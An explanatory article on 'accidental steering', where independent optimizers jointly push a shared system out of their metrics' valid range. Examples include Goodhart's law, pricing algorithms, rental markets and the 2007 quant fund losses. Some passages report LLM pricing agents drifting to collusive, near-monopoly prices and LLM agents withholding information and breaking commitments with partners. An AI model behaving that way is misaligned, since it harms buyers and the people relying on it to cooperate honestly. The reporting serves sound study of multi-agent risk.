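# Accidental steering: how many independent optimizers jointly break a shared system

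## What accidental steering is

Accidental steering occurs when several parties, each honestly raising its own measure of success, together push a shared system into a state where at least one of those measures stops tracking what its owner cares about. Nobody intends the result, and usually no party could have caused it alone. The parties may be people, firms or computer programs, and the shared system may be a market, a fishery, a body of research or a computer network. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists accidental steering as one of five ways optimization goes wrong when several parties are optimizing.

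### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is a person, firm or program that chooses its actions to raise some metric. The metric is rarely the optimizer's real goal. A school wants its pupils to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly, so the school tries to raise test scores. Learning is the goal, and the test score is the proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for it.

The stand-in can become less reliable once enough depends on it. Education Week (2008), drawing on a book by the testing researcher Daniel Koretz, reported that minority students in Texas in the 1990s made large gains on the state's high-stakes test but much smaller ones on NAEP, a national test. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first gains on the state test much more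 to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. Pupils did answer more questions correctly, but a higher score was a weaker sign of improved knowledge than it had been.

This is Goodhart's law. A measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its fame to Marilyn Strathern.

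The popular version is too strong, though, because some targets work. The Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* credits the four-hour limit on waits in British emergency departments with a 14% reduction in a measure of patient deaths. It is more accurate to say that every proxy metric has a valid range, meaning the states of the system in which the metric tracks its goal, and to ask what happens when optimization pushes the system out of that range.

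Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the ways this happens. Four of them need only a single optimizer:

- Regressional failure comes from noise, because whoever selects the highest scores selects lucky errors along with real quality. The goal still rises, but by less than the metric, and no choice of an imperfect metric avoids the gap.
- Extremal model insufficiency comes from a simplified picture of how metric and goal relate, one that was accurate enough in the conditions where the optimizer learned it. Further out, terms that were once too small to notice take over, as when someone fits a straight line to the flat part of a curve.
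- Extremal regime change occurs when the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, so that even an optimizer with a perfect grasp of the near side goes wrong on the far side. The relation between wind speed and height, for instance, changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air nearest the ground.
- Causal failure occurs when the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, even if the optimizer had understood that link correctly. A planner who uses a wind model to site a great many windmills changes the wind, and the model stops being right.

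These failures differ a lot in how much harm they do. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, and imagine someone who keeps only the states that score above a threshold, then keeps raising it. If the metric stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign case, the metric stops correlating with the goal at high thresholds, but the goal still rises. In the weak case, the goal stops rising before it reaches its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

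Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1. Their formula then puts the average goal value at about 0.8 times the bar when the bar is high, so raising the metric still raises the goal. They got the strong version from a discrepancy that takes extreme values far more often than the goal does, and mostly in states where the goal is low, so a very high score suggests a low goal value.

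### Manheim's definition

Each of these four failures can happen to a single optimizer. Manheim asked what changes when there are several. Manheim defines accidental steering as several agents changing a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, so that one of the four failures results. An agent here is any optimizer, human or machine, that acts on the system. The agent that fails does not trigger the failure alone, and often couldn't. The other agents may have anticipated what would happen.

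A broader definition covers all five of Manheim's modes. A multi-agent optimization failure occurs when an agent that can do well in some circumstances ends up damaging its own outcome because of what other agents do. This can happen with or without malice.

Manheim argues that some failure to anticipate other optimizers is unavoidable. Any model of a complicated system leaves things out, and other people's behaviour is an obvious thing to omit or treat as random noise. Manheim uses poker to show how fast the problem grows. In Texas Hold'em without betting, two players face about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and a third player multiplies that roughly a thousandfold. Betting makes the problem worse, because each player has to interpret the others' bets and allow for bluffing while the others do the same. Markets are harder still, because they lack poker's fixed rules and known number of players.

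Manheim's other four modes help define the limits of accidental steering. The closest to it is coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Manheim models it as a contest for a fixed resource that is divided among bidders in proportion to their bids. Suppose two research teams have 10 each to spend. If both raise their bids from 1 to 5, each still gets half the resource but has 5 left to do something with it instead of 9.

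Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, produced a different sort of clash with language models. They trained one model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles through, where drivers pull to the right, and another on Indian rules, where drivers pull to the left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without this training, even though each had learned a good rule. Accidental steering requires a metric to stop tracking a goal because the system has moved out of range, and that happens in neither example. The distinction is not always this clear, and Manheim's own text at one point describes an example of accidental steering as a coordination failure.

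The remaining three modes all involve an opponent and a victim. In adversarial optimization, the opponent picks out the situations that the victim's model handles badly. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent plants false evidence for the victim to learn from, or hides true evidence. In goal co-option, the crudest of the three, the opponent controls the machinery that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses that control to change what the victim does.

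### Group overoptimization

Manheim illustrates accidental steering with two small models. In one, group overoptimization, each agent's metric M equals its goal G up to some limit a. Past that limit, the metric falls as the goal rises, and M = M(a) − G, where M(a) is the metric's value at the limit. Each agent alone can move the metric by less than a, but together they can move it by more.

If the limit is 10 and each agent adds 4, the metric and the goal are both 4 with one agent and both 8 with two. A third agent raises the metric to 12, and the flipped equation then gives a goal of 10 − 12 = −2. This last addition raises the metric by 4 and lowers the goal by 10. Blaming the third agent in particular would be unfair, because the order is arbitrary and removing any one of the three returns the metric and the goal to 8.

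This literal reading makes the goal drop abruptly at the limit, from 10 when the metric is exactly 10 to about zero just above it. Manheim writes only of a reversal of direction, so a gentler version may be closer to the intention, with the goal peaking at 10 and then falling at the rate it rose. In that version, three agents finish with a goal of 8, the same as two agents, so the third agent's work is merely wasted. A fourth agent would lower the goal to 4. The harm a group does by overshooting depends heavily on whether the drop is abrupt, and the toy model can't settle that for any real system.

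### Catastrophic threshold failure

Manheim's other model hides the danger better. Each agent i controls a variable of its own, xᵢ, and its metric is simply that variable. All the agents have the same goal:

- G = a + (sum of all the xᵢ), as long as the sum is at most T
- G = a − (sum of all the xᵢ), once the sum is above T

Here a is a constant and T is the threshold. Suppose a = 5, T = 10 and there are five agents, each at 1.9. The sum is 9.5 and the shared goal is worth 14.5. Now each agent makes a small improvement, from 1.9 to 2.1.

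| Agents that have moved to 2.1 | Sum of all xᵢ | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 10.1 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | −5.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 | −5.5 |

Every metric has gone up by 0.2, and the goal has gone from 14.5 to −5.5.

In the upper rows, the first two agents to move improve the goal. If they check the goal as well as the metric, they find good evidence that raising x is the right thing to do. That evidence is reliable until the third move, which causes the big loss. The loss is also hard to reverse. Once all five have moved, an agent that returns to 1.9 improves the goal by only 0.2, and three agents have to return to undo the big loss.

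How high one agent can safely go also depends on the other agents. If the other four are at 1.9, the fifth can go up to 2.4 before the sum passes 10. If the other four are at 2.1, the fifth has to stay at or below 1.6, so the valid range of its metric has shrunk even though it has done nothing. Adding an agent has the same effect. If a sixth agent joins at the old, safe level of 1.9, the sum is 11.4 and the goal is −6.4, although none of the existing agents has changed anything.

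The agents could avoid breaking the system if they knew T and could see the sum, but in the model they can't see each other's variables. Manheim remarks that people often fail to identify constraints like T until something breaks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy starts to work against its goal. If that is right, publishing everyone's numbers would help less than the toy model suggests, because the agents would know the sum but not T.

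### Why a common goal is not enough

The five agents in the threshold model have the same goal. An agent that knew it was about to cross the threshold would stop, because it and every other agent would lose 20. They fail because each acts on a number that contains no information about the total.

Having many agents makes this worse. An agent looking for improvement tends to find it in whatever nobody else is working on yet, because the easy gains are there. Uncoordinated optimizers therefore spread out over the system and push on more and more of its parts at once, including parts that no one was watching. Manheim cites academic statistics as a case. Researchers under pressure to publish keep finding new ways to lower their standards of rigour, and a journal that blocks one of these is still exposed to others.

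The opposite arrangement, a monoculture, is also dangerous. Its parties rely on the same or similar models, data or rules, so they act and err alike. In the threshold model, all five step from 1.9 to 2.1 on the same day, with no 14.7 or 14.9 along the way and no chance for anyone to stop after the third. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates how alike copies of one AI model can be. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another of the company's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited bandwidth, had no other means to coordinate, and swamped it. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

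Researchers on AI agents now largely accept the general point. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that even if each system acts as people intend, the group may not, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

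*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version by constructing two agents that are each safe alone. One never requests any tool, and the other, run by itself, halts on every input. When the two can send each other numbers, the pair is unsafe on at least one input. This proves that testing agents one at a time cannot be sufficient in general. The proof doesn't show how often real pairs behave like the constructed one, and it involves no metric, so it supports Manheim's picture only indirectly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which deals with AI agents drawing on a shared reserve, is closer to that picture. The failure there comes from the cumulative effect of many withdrawals, each of which meets a current need.

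Communication helps agents in the threshold model, provided they know T, but the record with actual AI agents is mixed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language models that were told to maximize the group's total revenue and could share information without penalty. In identical conditions, some reached about 80% of the best possible performance and others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld or delayed information. *CooperBench* (2026) found that letting coding agents communicate did not by itself improve their coordination. They broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. These are coordination failures in Manheim's sense, not steering, but they give reason to doubt that a shared goal and open communication are enough.

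### Social dilemmas and adversaries

Accidental steering resembles a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting but all end up worse off if everyone acts. The difference is that a social dilemma can persist even when everyone understands it. Suppose an act gives whoever does it 3 and takes 1 from each of five parties, including the actor. Acting leaves the actor 2 better off whatever the others do, but if all five act, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. The parties can all know and agree on these figures and still act. In the threshold model, by contrast, showing everyone the sum and the threshold ends the problem immediately, because no one wants to cross the threshold.

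Hammond and colleagues make much the same distinction. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents share a goal and conflict when their goals differ, and they class social dilemmas as conflict. The threshold model is miscoordination under this scheme. Many real cases will be mixtures. Overfishing is one of Manheim's examples of a catastrophic threshold, and Manheim notes that fishing groups are typically selfish rather than collaborating, which makes the dynamics more extreme. A useful test is to ask how much of the harm would remain if all the parties were told everything. That part comes from a social dilemma, and the rest comes from accidental steering.

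Adversarial optimization also differs in that an opponent gains by exploiting errors in another party's model or metric, and would lose out if the victim's metric were fixed. None of the five agents at −5.5 is in that position, and any of them would welcome a better metric for everyone. Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. It fits the adversarial case better than the accidental one. An accident can turn into an attack once one of the parties notices what is happening and sees a way to make money from it.

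### Four questions for a real case

Real cases don't arrive with their equations attached. Four questions recover most of what the toy models make explicit.

**What does each party optimize?** The answer has to name a goal and a proxy metric for each party separately. The threshold model has five metrics and one goal, and a description that combines them into what "the market" or "the platform" was trying to do leaves out the failure.

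**Where was its metric valid?** A metric that never tracked its goal had no valid range, so nobody can have steered it out of one. A claim of accidental steering therefore needs evidence that the metric once worked and later stopped working. Showing that it stopped usually takes an independent measure of the goal, as NAEP was for the Texas scores. Such measures are often missing, and not always by chance. Koretz told Education Week that officials had often rebuffed researchers who asked to study their state tests, because it is "politically rather hard" to ask a state chief whether the scores are inflated.

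Optimizers are coupled when one's actions change another's data, metric or outcome, and the type of coupling largely determines who can notice what is happening. In group overoptimization, the agents share a metric, so an agent that has added 4 to it and sees a reading of 12 can tell that others are changing it too. In the threshold model, only the outcome couples the agents, and an agent watching its own metric sees 2.1 whether the system is thriving or wrecked. Coupling through data is slower, because one party's output becomes part of what another learns from, and the trouble may surface only when the second party next updates its model.

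Manheim's definition requires that the failing optimizer damage its own outcome, which is narrower than ordinary usage. Suppose ten factories each keep their discharge under a private target, and together they poison a river. If they draw their own water from it, they have harmed themselves and the definition applies. If only a town downstream drinks the water, and no factory ever had the town's health among its goals, then no factory has damaged its own outcome and the definition does not apply, though the harm may be just as great. The definition does not require the whole system to break down. A market or a network can keep running while one party's success on its own metric leaves that party worse off.

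## Pricing algorithms that ignore their rivals

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology book by Peter Lawrence, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out how the sellers set their prices by checking the page daily. Once a day, one seller, profnath, reset its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

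The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds. The more expensive copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Somebody evidently noticed, because the next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's price.

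Neither rule was faulty on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, so it needed a price high enough to cover buying the book from someone else. If a rival's price stays at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes after that. Each rule works as long as something outside the pair, such as a cost, holds the other price in place. When each price depends only on the other, prices climb whenever the two factors multiply to more than 1. Because profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% was enough.

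This is a fairly clean case of accidental steering. Profnath went on having the cheapest new copy and bordeebook went on restoring its 27% margin, so both proxy metrics looked fine while the chance of selling a book disappeared. It was also a cheap accident, and a ceiling on the price in either program would have stopped it. (Eisen and friends did start to wonder how one might exploit sellers this predictable, which would have made it something other than an accident.)

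A common way of setting prices can make a rent 10% too high without any seller looking at another seller's price. An error of that size might go unnoticed, unlike a paperback priced at $23 million.

### Fitting demand without the rivals

In estimate-then-optimize pricing, a firm fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, then charges the price that the curve predicts will earn the most. It adds the new price and sales figure to the data and repeats the process. The model leaves out rivals' prices, perhaps because the firm cannot see them in time or prefers a simpler model. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that it omits or distorts something that affects the outcome.

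Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Each firm's sales are

q = 105 − 2p + 0.5r

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Raising its own price by 1 loses the firm 2 sales, and a rise of 1 in the rival's price brings it half a sale.

If the firm knows this equation, its best price against a given r is (105 + 0.5r)/4. When both firms charge 30, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the Nash price, which serves here as the competitive price. At that price, each firm sells 60 units and earns 1,800. A single owner maximizing the firms' joint profit would charge 35 for each product, sell 52.5 units of each and earn 1,837.5 on each.

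Suppose each firm fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the rival's price varies independently of the firm's own, it only adds noise to the data. The firm estimates the correct slope, −2, and the two firms end up at 30. But if the two prices have always moved together, then each time the firm raised its price by 1, it lost 2 sales and regained half a sale because the rival's price also rose by 1. The firm therefore estimates a slope of −1.5 and concludes that sales are 105 − 1.5p. The best price on that curve is 35, which is also the price that maximizes the two firms' joint profit, so both firms charge it even though neither knows the other exists.

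This is omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a factor that is correlated with one it includes, it attributes the effects of both to the included factor. Intermediate correlations between the two firms' past prices lead to intermediate prices. The table shows the prices the firms settle on at different correlations, assuming that their past prices vary equally and each firm keeps charging about its past average.

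| Correlation between the two prices | Slope each firm estimates | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.25 | 28.0 | 1,764 |
| 0 | −2.00 | 30.0 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | −1.75 | 32.3 | 1,827 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 35.0 | 1,837.5 |

The firm at 35 is unlikely to notice its mistake, because its forecast is correct at that price. Its fitted line predicts 52.5 sales, and it makes 52.5 sales. If the firms' prices have moved in perfect step, the wrong line also fits the whole history perfectly. The error shows only if one firm changes its price alone. A cut from 35 to 31 would bring in 60.5 sales if the rival kept its price the same, but the line predicts 58.5. The line's valid range, in the sense used earlier, is therefore a range of histories, not of prices. The line predicts the effect of a price change as long as rivals' past prices have not moved with the firm's own.

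### How independent prices come to move together

All of this depends on the correlation, and it isn't obvious why there would be one if firms set their prices separately. William Cooper and colleagues showed in 2015 that sellers who ignore each other can get stuck above, at or below the competitive price, but they constructed a short price history to produce each outcome. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, asked which outcome follows from ordinary starting data.

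Each firm in the model begins with an exploration phase, posting random prices around its own average, independently of the others. This phase represents whatever price history a firm has when it switches on its software, including years of manual pricing. After that, the firms stop experimenting and only estimate and optimize.

In the example above, suppose both firms explore for ten periods around an average price of 20, with a standard deviation of 1, no correlation between their prices and no noise in demand. At the first fit, each firm correctly estimates a slope of −2 and raises its price to 28.75, the best reply to a rival who charges 20. Because both firms raise their prices at the same time, each firm's history now contains ten periods when both prices were low and one when both were high. The increase is so much larger than the earlier variation that the correlation rises from 0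 to about 0.87. The next fit gives a slope of about −1.56 and a price of 34.0, and the one after that gives a price of 34.7.

The same effect occurs when the firms start with high prices. If they explore around 45, both first drop their prices to about 31.9. A joint drop creates the same sort of correlation as a joint rise, and at the next fit both firms raise their prices to 34.7.

The central step in the proof by Baek and colleagues is that the correlation persists over time. If the firms start low, every price is above its own running average. For the pattern to break, one firm's price would have to be the first to fall back to its average. At that moment, its latest price adds nothing to the firm's estimate of the slope, which stays the same. But its rivals' averages are still rising, which raises its estimate of demand and pushes its price up again. So no firm can be the first to cross,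 every price stays above its average, and the correlation stays positive. The same argument applies, with the directions reversed, to firms that start high.

The theorem requires that every firm start below its best reply to the others' average price, or that every firm start above it. Starting prices of 20 and 25 qualify in the example because both are below the firms' best replies, which are 29.4 and 28.75. Starting prices of 20 and 40 don't, because one is below the firm's best reply and the other is above. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible starting pairs qualify, whatever the demand. For demand like the example's, two starting prices drawn at random from a band around the competitive price have at least a 44% chance of qualifying. If more firms join and start between the first two, this guaranteed chance rises slightly, towards 47%. These figures are minimums, since prices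 also end up too high from some starting points that don't qualify.

The final price depends on the starting price. When all firms explore around the same price, with very little noise, and then run for a long time, a starting price between 30 and 35 stays where it is. A starting price below 30 or above 35 moves to 35, the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit. Firms that start below 30 therefore end up charging more than firms that start between 30 and 35.

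More exploration noise weakens the effect. If the ten exploratory prices have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the joint jump to 28.75 stands out much less, and the second fit gives 29.9 instead of 34.0. According to the theorem, prices still pass 30 eventually, but they take longer.

Baek and colleagues also ran the method in a simulated rental market. They used census data for 801 representative rentals and 920 households in central Boston, and adapted a model of renters' choices from earlier work on apartment pricing. Each rental acted as a separate firm. Average starting rents ranged from 80% to 130% of actual rents, and firms explored for 50 periods before using estimate-then-optimize pricing for 450. The median final rent was above the competitive level for most starting points, and even the tenth percentile was above it unless starting rents were close to that level. In a separate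 set of runs, rents were already too high after five periods, and most of the increase had happened by the fiftieth. For comparison, a single owner of all 801 rentals would have charged around 25% more than the competitive rent.

The simulation shows that the result holds with realistic demand and hundreds of unequal products, which the theorem doesn't cover. It can't show whether Boston rents are already inflated, because it assumes that the observed rents are competitive and calculates costs to match. It also assumes that all 801 landlords use the same method, which is not true of any real city, and that they all stop experimenting at once.

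### Whether the high prices last

The main reply, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), changes that last assumption. It studies nearly the same sellers, which it calls oblivious, but has them keep adding a small random amount to every price. It compares them with informed sellers, who include rivals' prices in the demand model.

If the random variation never fades, an oblivious seller's history gradually fills with price changes unrelated to its rivals. The early joint jump becomes a smaller and smaller part of the data, so the estimated slope goes back to −2 and prices return to the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi prove this for cases where the exploration is strong relative to the effect of the omitted prices. All 18 of their simulated set-ups violated this demanding condition by one or two orders of magnitude, and the sellers still converged on the competitive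 price, so the result is probably much more general than the proof.

If the variation fades away, as standard advice for a single seller suggests, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range, depending on luck. In simulations where two sellers reduced their exploration on the same schedule, prices ended above the competitive level in most runs. When one seller explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi therefore consider the high prices brittle, because they require a symmetry that sellers are unlikely to reach without arranging it. They argue that high prices among oblivious sellers are better understood as "failures to learn than as emergent collusion".

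They also argue that sellers have a reason to keep exploring. The seller that explores most ends up with a nearly correct estimate of its own slope, and its losses per period, compared with the best reply to its rivals' actual prices, shrink towards zero. The others generally keep losing. Each seller therefore wants to explore more than the rest, so all of them end up experimenting permanently. In the example, though, random variation with a standard deviation of 1 costs a firm 2 per period out of 1,800, and a standard deviation of 3 costs it 18.

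Informed sellers avoid this cost. They can separate the effect of their own price from the effect of their rivals' prices, so they can experiment less and less and still learn the right slope. In a mixed market, they earn the competitive profit, while oblivious sellers earn less because they are still losing profit to experiments. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does better by becoming informed, whatever the others do, and that a market of informed sellers charges competitive prices.

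The two papers don't contradict each other mathematically. Wu and Zeevi describe the results of Baek and colleagues as complementary, covering the case where exploration has stopped. The papers disagree about which case is typical. The argument for competitive prices has a gap, because its comparison of strategies takes for granted that oblivious sellers are already exploring permanently and bearing the cost. Two oblivious sellers who have stopped at 35 earn 1,837.5 each, which is more than the 1,800 they would get as informed competitors. Their forecasts are also coming true, so they see no reason in their own records to start experimenting again. A seller who did so anyway, or who began to track its rival's price, would find that it could earn about 1,876 by dropping to 30.6 while the rival stayed at 35. The high price therefore lasts until one of them does this, and when that happens depends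 more on the habits of pricing departments than on the theory.

### Algorithms that watch their rivals

Most of the worry about pricing software has been about programs that do see each other's prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues prompted it in 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their simulations, firms set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that gradually learns how much each action is worth in each situation. After enough training, the programs kept prices above the competitive level through strategies resembling reward and punishment, which nobody had programmed. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices, then gradually raised them over several periods. However, the training is long and costly, and Baek and colleagues note that the result depends on careful tuning of what past information the programs use, how much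 weight they give future profit and how often they experiment.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms, one copy per firm. Each copy received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions came in two versions, both of which said to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. One version pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, while the other only repeated that profit was what mattered. Over 300 periods, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the second version, with total profits close to a monopolist's. The main findings held for GPT-5.2.

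Fish and colleagues then tested whether concern about a price war was part of the reason. They rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. This is good evidence that such concern raises prices, but the effect was modest, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans explicitly mentioned price wars.

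The two mechanisms can produce the same price, but they would react differently to a price cut. A Q-learning program or a language model detects a rival's cut and tends to retaliate. If an oblivious seller charges 35 and its rival drops to 31, the seller observes only that its own sales fall from 52.5 to 50.5, which it treats as random variation. A rule against retaliation would do nothing here, because oblivious sellers don't retaliate. Better information would help them, but Q-learning programs and language models already have it and use it to keep prices up.

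Field evidence is thin by comparison. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues in 2024, examined pricing software at German petrol stations. Baek and colleagues count it among the growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice, while Wu and Zeevi call the empirical record sparse. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. An investigator can't tell from higher margins alone which mechanism is at work, or whether the software simply detected that customers would pay more. To distinguish these explanations, one would want to see what happens after one seller changes its price for its own reasons.

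### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law has trouble with both mechanisms because its main tool is a ban on agreements, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces in Britain. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that the central prohibition applies where conduct amounts to "an agreement or concerted practice" between businesses. In 2016 the CMA dealt with two online poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to do so. The book sellers of 2011 used the same marketplace, and their software produced far stranger prices, but there is no sign that they had agreed on anything.

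The legal test makes sense for human cartels, which usually have to communicate to agree on a price and enforce it. Firms using estimate-then-optimize pricing don't communicate and have no agreement to enforce. An investigator reading their emails and code would find firms trying to earn as much as they could from a demand curve they believed in. The two firms charging 35 fully meet the US Justice Department's standard that "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions".

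The RealPage cases are different. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, alleging that the software set rents using nonpublic, competitively sensitive information that landlords shared (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Renters brought their own suits in late 2022 and early 2023. They sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and a federal court approved settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants, who are landlords and property managers, deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

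Competitors allegedly passed private data to a common adviser and took its advice on rents. Whether or not this was true, it was conduct the law could address. The government's settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025, deals with that conduct. Under the terms listed in REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, the software would have to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it sets rents, and any nonpublic data used to train it would have to be at least 12 months old.

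Those terms may well be right for the conduct alleged, but they wouldn't address the problem that Baek and colleagues describe. A landlord who uses no one else's data corresponds to the oblivious seller in their model. Restrictions on sharing could even make the problem more common if they led landlords to ignore their rivals altogether. They need not have that effect, because the terms concern nonpublic information and landlords can still look up advertised rents. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers need to know only their rivals' prices, not their sales.

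The CMA can also open a market investigation and order remedies without first establishing that the businesses reached any understanding. Alternatively, a regulator could judge a pricing program by its results. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews work on using regret, the amount an algorithm loses compared with better choices it could have made, to regulate algorithmic collusion. A firm that keeps its price at 35 when it could earn about 38 more per period at 30.6 has high regret, and a regulator can show this without finding an agreement. But to calculate regret, the regulator needs the true demand curve. If the two firms' prices have always moved together, the curve can't be estimated from their combined records, and someone will have to run an experiment.

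### Who is harmed

When both prices go from 30 to 35 in the example, buyers pay 5 more on each of the 105 units they still buy and give up 15 units they would otherwise have bought. They lose 562.5 in total, while the sellers together gain 75.

This case fits Manheim's definition awkwardly, because the definition requires the failing optimizer to damage its own outcome. Each seller's metric is flawed in that sense, since its model is wrong and, given what its rival charges, the error costs it about 38 per period. But if both sellers correct their models, each goes back to earning 1,800, which is less than they earn with the error. The buyers are more like the town downstream of the factories, since they bear nearly all the harm and their welfare was never among the sellers' goals. The definition fits well only when the error runs the other way. Sellers whose past prices happened to move in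 opposite directions overestimate how sensitive their customers are to price. In the first row of the table, these sellers charge 28 and earn less than they would under ordinary competition, while their buyers pay less.

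## Similar investment funds selling at once

Unlike the sellers in the pricing example, who mostly gained from their mistake, the hedge funds in this case lost heavily from theirs. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable funds lost far more than they had expected from their risk estimates, even though the American stock market rose on the first two bad days. The most likely explanation is that many funds held much the same shares, so when one or a few of them sold in a hurry, the rest lost money and sold too.

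### Market-neutral funds and their risk models

Most of the worst-hit funds were quantitative and market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well (long positions) and bets against an equal value of shares it expects to do badly (short positions). To bet against shares, the fund borrows them, sells them and buys them back later. If the whole market falls by 5%, the short positions gain about as much as the long ones lose, so the fund's profit depends on the difference in performance between the two groups. A quantitative fund picks both groups with statistical models of past prices and company accounts, and may hold several hundred positions at once.

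That difference is usually small, so funds magnify it with leverage. A fund with $25 million of capital might hold $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short ones, which is leverage of 8:1. A net gain or loss of $2 million on those positions is then 8% of the fund's capital.

A fund uses a risk model to decide how much leverage is safe. The model uses past returns to estimate how widely the portfolio's value is likely to swing, usually as a standard deviation. It also breaks the portfolio down by factors, which are traits such as company size or recent price gains that make groups of shares move together. The fund can then check that its hundreds of positions aren't all the same bet. The fund wants to make money without risking a loss it can't survive, and the estimated swing is its proxy metric for that risk.

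### The week of 6 August

Outsiders can't see what hedge funds trade, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, built a simple market-neutral strategy and ran it on the actual prices of more than 3,600 American shares. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, with larger positions in the shares that strayed furthest from the average. It makes money when those moves partly reverse, as they often do. Someone in a hurry to sell pushes a price down for a while, and whoever buys from them earns a little when it recovers.

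| August 2007 | Test strategy at 2:1 | Test strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

In 2006, the strategy's daily returns at 2:1 leverage had a standard deviation of 0.52%. Based on that, the loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations. If returns were independent and followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur less than once in ten trillion three-day periods. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Such figures are better evidence that the risk models were wrong than that the funds were extraordinarily unlucky.

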